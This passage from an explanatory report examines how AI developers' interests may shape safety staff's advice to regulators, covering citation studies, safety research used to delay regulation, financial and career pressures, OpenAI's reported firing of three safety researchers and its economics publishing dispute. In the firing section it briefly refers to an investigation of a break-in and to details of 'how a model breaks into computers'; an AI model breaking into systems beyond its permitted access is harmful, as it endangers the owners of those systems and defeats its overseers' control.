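Businesses relied mostly on websites, while trade associations cited far more law. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which companies write informally and their associations make the legal case. This is another reason to read a developer's statements alongside those of its trade associations.

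About half of the comments from businesses cited the business's own work, and other types of organization cited theirs about as often. Thirty-eight organizations, including businesses, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. That comparison includes only 117 business citations, and the researchers treat it as a lead for further study.

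These results count against the idea that companies win arguments by overwhelming regulators with research, at least in public comments. They are much weaker evidence about safety staff, because the "business" group includes companies of every kind and a company's comment usually gives its official position. A safety researcher who wrote in a personal capacity would count as an individual, the group that cited research least. The study did not measure whether the evidence changed any rule.

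Still, an official can look up a source that a university cites, but may have to trust what a developer's employee says about an unpublished test.

### Safety research as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work itself to avoid or weaken regulation. They build on an earlier analysis of file-sharing software, whose designers wrote the code to try to get around copyright law. One of their AI examples is Google's response to a 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. Google wanted priority for techniques that protect privacy and said these would make it hard to give regulators direct access to its data. The techniques might protect users, but they would also have kept regulators away from the data.

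Their argument about testing is the most relevant to safety staff. Companies promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and they describe their tests as rigorous enough to detect when it does. When governments consider binding rules, the same companies say that the science of testing is not yet mature enough. They then fund more research, which makes their voluntary promises look more credible while binding rules are delayed.

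Amodei, for example, wrote in response to SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called the science "nascent" in 2023. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly complains that the testing agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US government in August 2024 gave industry expertise the leading role, while much of the technology industry was opposing SB 1047.

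The companies' two claims can both be true. A test can be good enough for a developer that revises it every few months and still too crude to write into a statute. Anthropic eventually leaned toward SB 1047, partly because the bill would push companies to invest in the science. But testing methods will probably always lag behind the newest models, so "the science is too young" can be an argument for waiting forever. A researcher who makes that argument is more helpful to an official if they also say what the law should require in the meantime.

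Later events partly support Yew and Judge. The companies' voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent legislation, since California, New York and Illinois all passed laws requiring developers to publish one. But each state let developers decide most of what their frameworks say. The laws were modeled on the voluntary frameworks and were lighter as a result.

Safety research can also support the case for regulation. When employees of several developers told Newsom in 2024 that testing for severe risks was feasible, they relied on much the same science that others called immature. Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques fail to protect people, or that the researchers who develop them have bad motives. A researcher may build a good test hoping legislators will require it, and then see the company's lobbyists cite it as proof that no law is needed.

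### What may bias staff advice

Shares in the company are the most obvious source of bias. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million in shares and is considering testifying for a liability rule that would lower the company's value by 2%. The rule would cost the researcher $100,000, but if the testimony raises its chance of passing by only one percentage point, the expected loss from testifying is $1,000, which is a weak reason to mislead a legislature. As with the donors, shares probably bias researchers more by encouraging wishful thinking about the company. They can also make a rule that would mainly hurt competitors look better.

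Hiring can bias advice the other way, because many people who join safety teams are already worried about AI. Suppose 80% of a team favored strict regulation before joining and 85% favor it now. Support has risen by only five percentage points, so an official who attributes the full 85% to what insiders have seen would overestimate how much working at the company changed their views. Those who favor strict regulation may still be right, but most of them would have given the same opinion before they were hired.

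People who work on the same problems also come to share assumptions about which risks matter. None of the 50 practices in the 2023 survey dealt specifically with copyright, lost jobs or police use of AI. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed complained that people overlook military and surveillance uses because they focus on text and image generation. Safety staff might therefore give strict advice about biological weapons but none on subjects where advice would cost their employer more.

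A company can influence its staff without giving orders. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". CNN (2026) reported that Anthropic thanked him for his work but noted that he had not been its head of safety. His remark suggests that pressure exists even at a company known for caution, although it is unclear from the remark which decisions he meant.

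### The safety researchers OpenAI fired

The career risk to employees became much more visible in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

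EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that the researchers considered their work with external safety groups part of their jobs, while OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". Nobody outside the company can settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting some information, because details of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals.

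CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the researchers also argued their dismissal would make other safety workers afraid to raise concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who are unsure where the company draws the line between helping an outside evaluator and leaking will probably avoid even some of the help it allows. The firings came at about the time that Curi described elite researchers leading a rebellion inside the AI companies. Researchers as a group may have some influence over their employers because they are hard to replace, but that did not protect these three from being fired.

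Career pressure can also work against the employer's interests. A researcher who hopes to move to a safety nonprofit, or who wants the respect of colleagues worried about AI risk, may hesitate to call a strict bill badly designed.

### Company review and the OpenAI economists

Company review can change what officials hear without changing anyone's mind, because the company may decide which research its staff can publish. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, resigned in September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality work. In a parting message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI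 Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which reproduces part of the WIRED report.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should talk about hard subjects but, as a leader in AI, should also "build the solutions" and not only point out problems. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*, OpenAI said that its economists still published rigorous analysis. The news aggregator Briefly adds that the company pointed to its hiring of a chief economist and expansion of the team's work.

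WIRED relied on four people familiar with the matter, and Cunningham declined to comment. The published accounts do not identify a finished study that OpenAI suppressed, so they are better evidence of a dispute over the team's purpose than of censorship. Kwon's memo fits that reading. A company may reasonably want its researchers to work on solutions, but if it requires a solution with every finding about lost jobs, the public may never see the findings that lack one.

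The economists were not safety staff and were not recommending a particular law, but OpenAI had once housed economic research in its AGI Readiness team, which prepared for highly capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the company disbanded the team in October 2024, moved the economists and spread the other staff among different groups. Cunningham later joined METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. He can now share his views with officials without OpenAI's review, but he no longer sees the company's new data.

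In the 2023 survey, 98% of safety experts agreed that, before publishing a paper, labs should check whether it could cause harm, for example by helping someone design a biochemical weapon. A company could also use this review to hold back a paper because it would embarrass the company or help the case for a new law. An official who never sees the paper can't tell why the company held it back.
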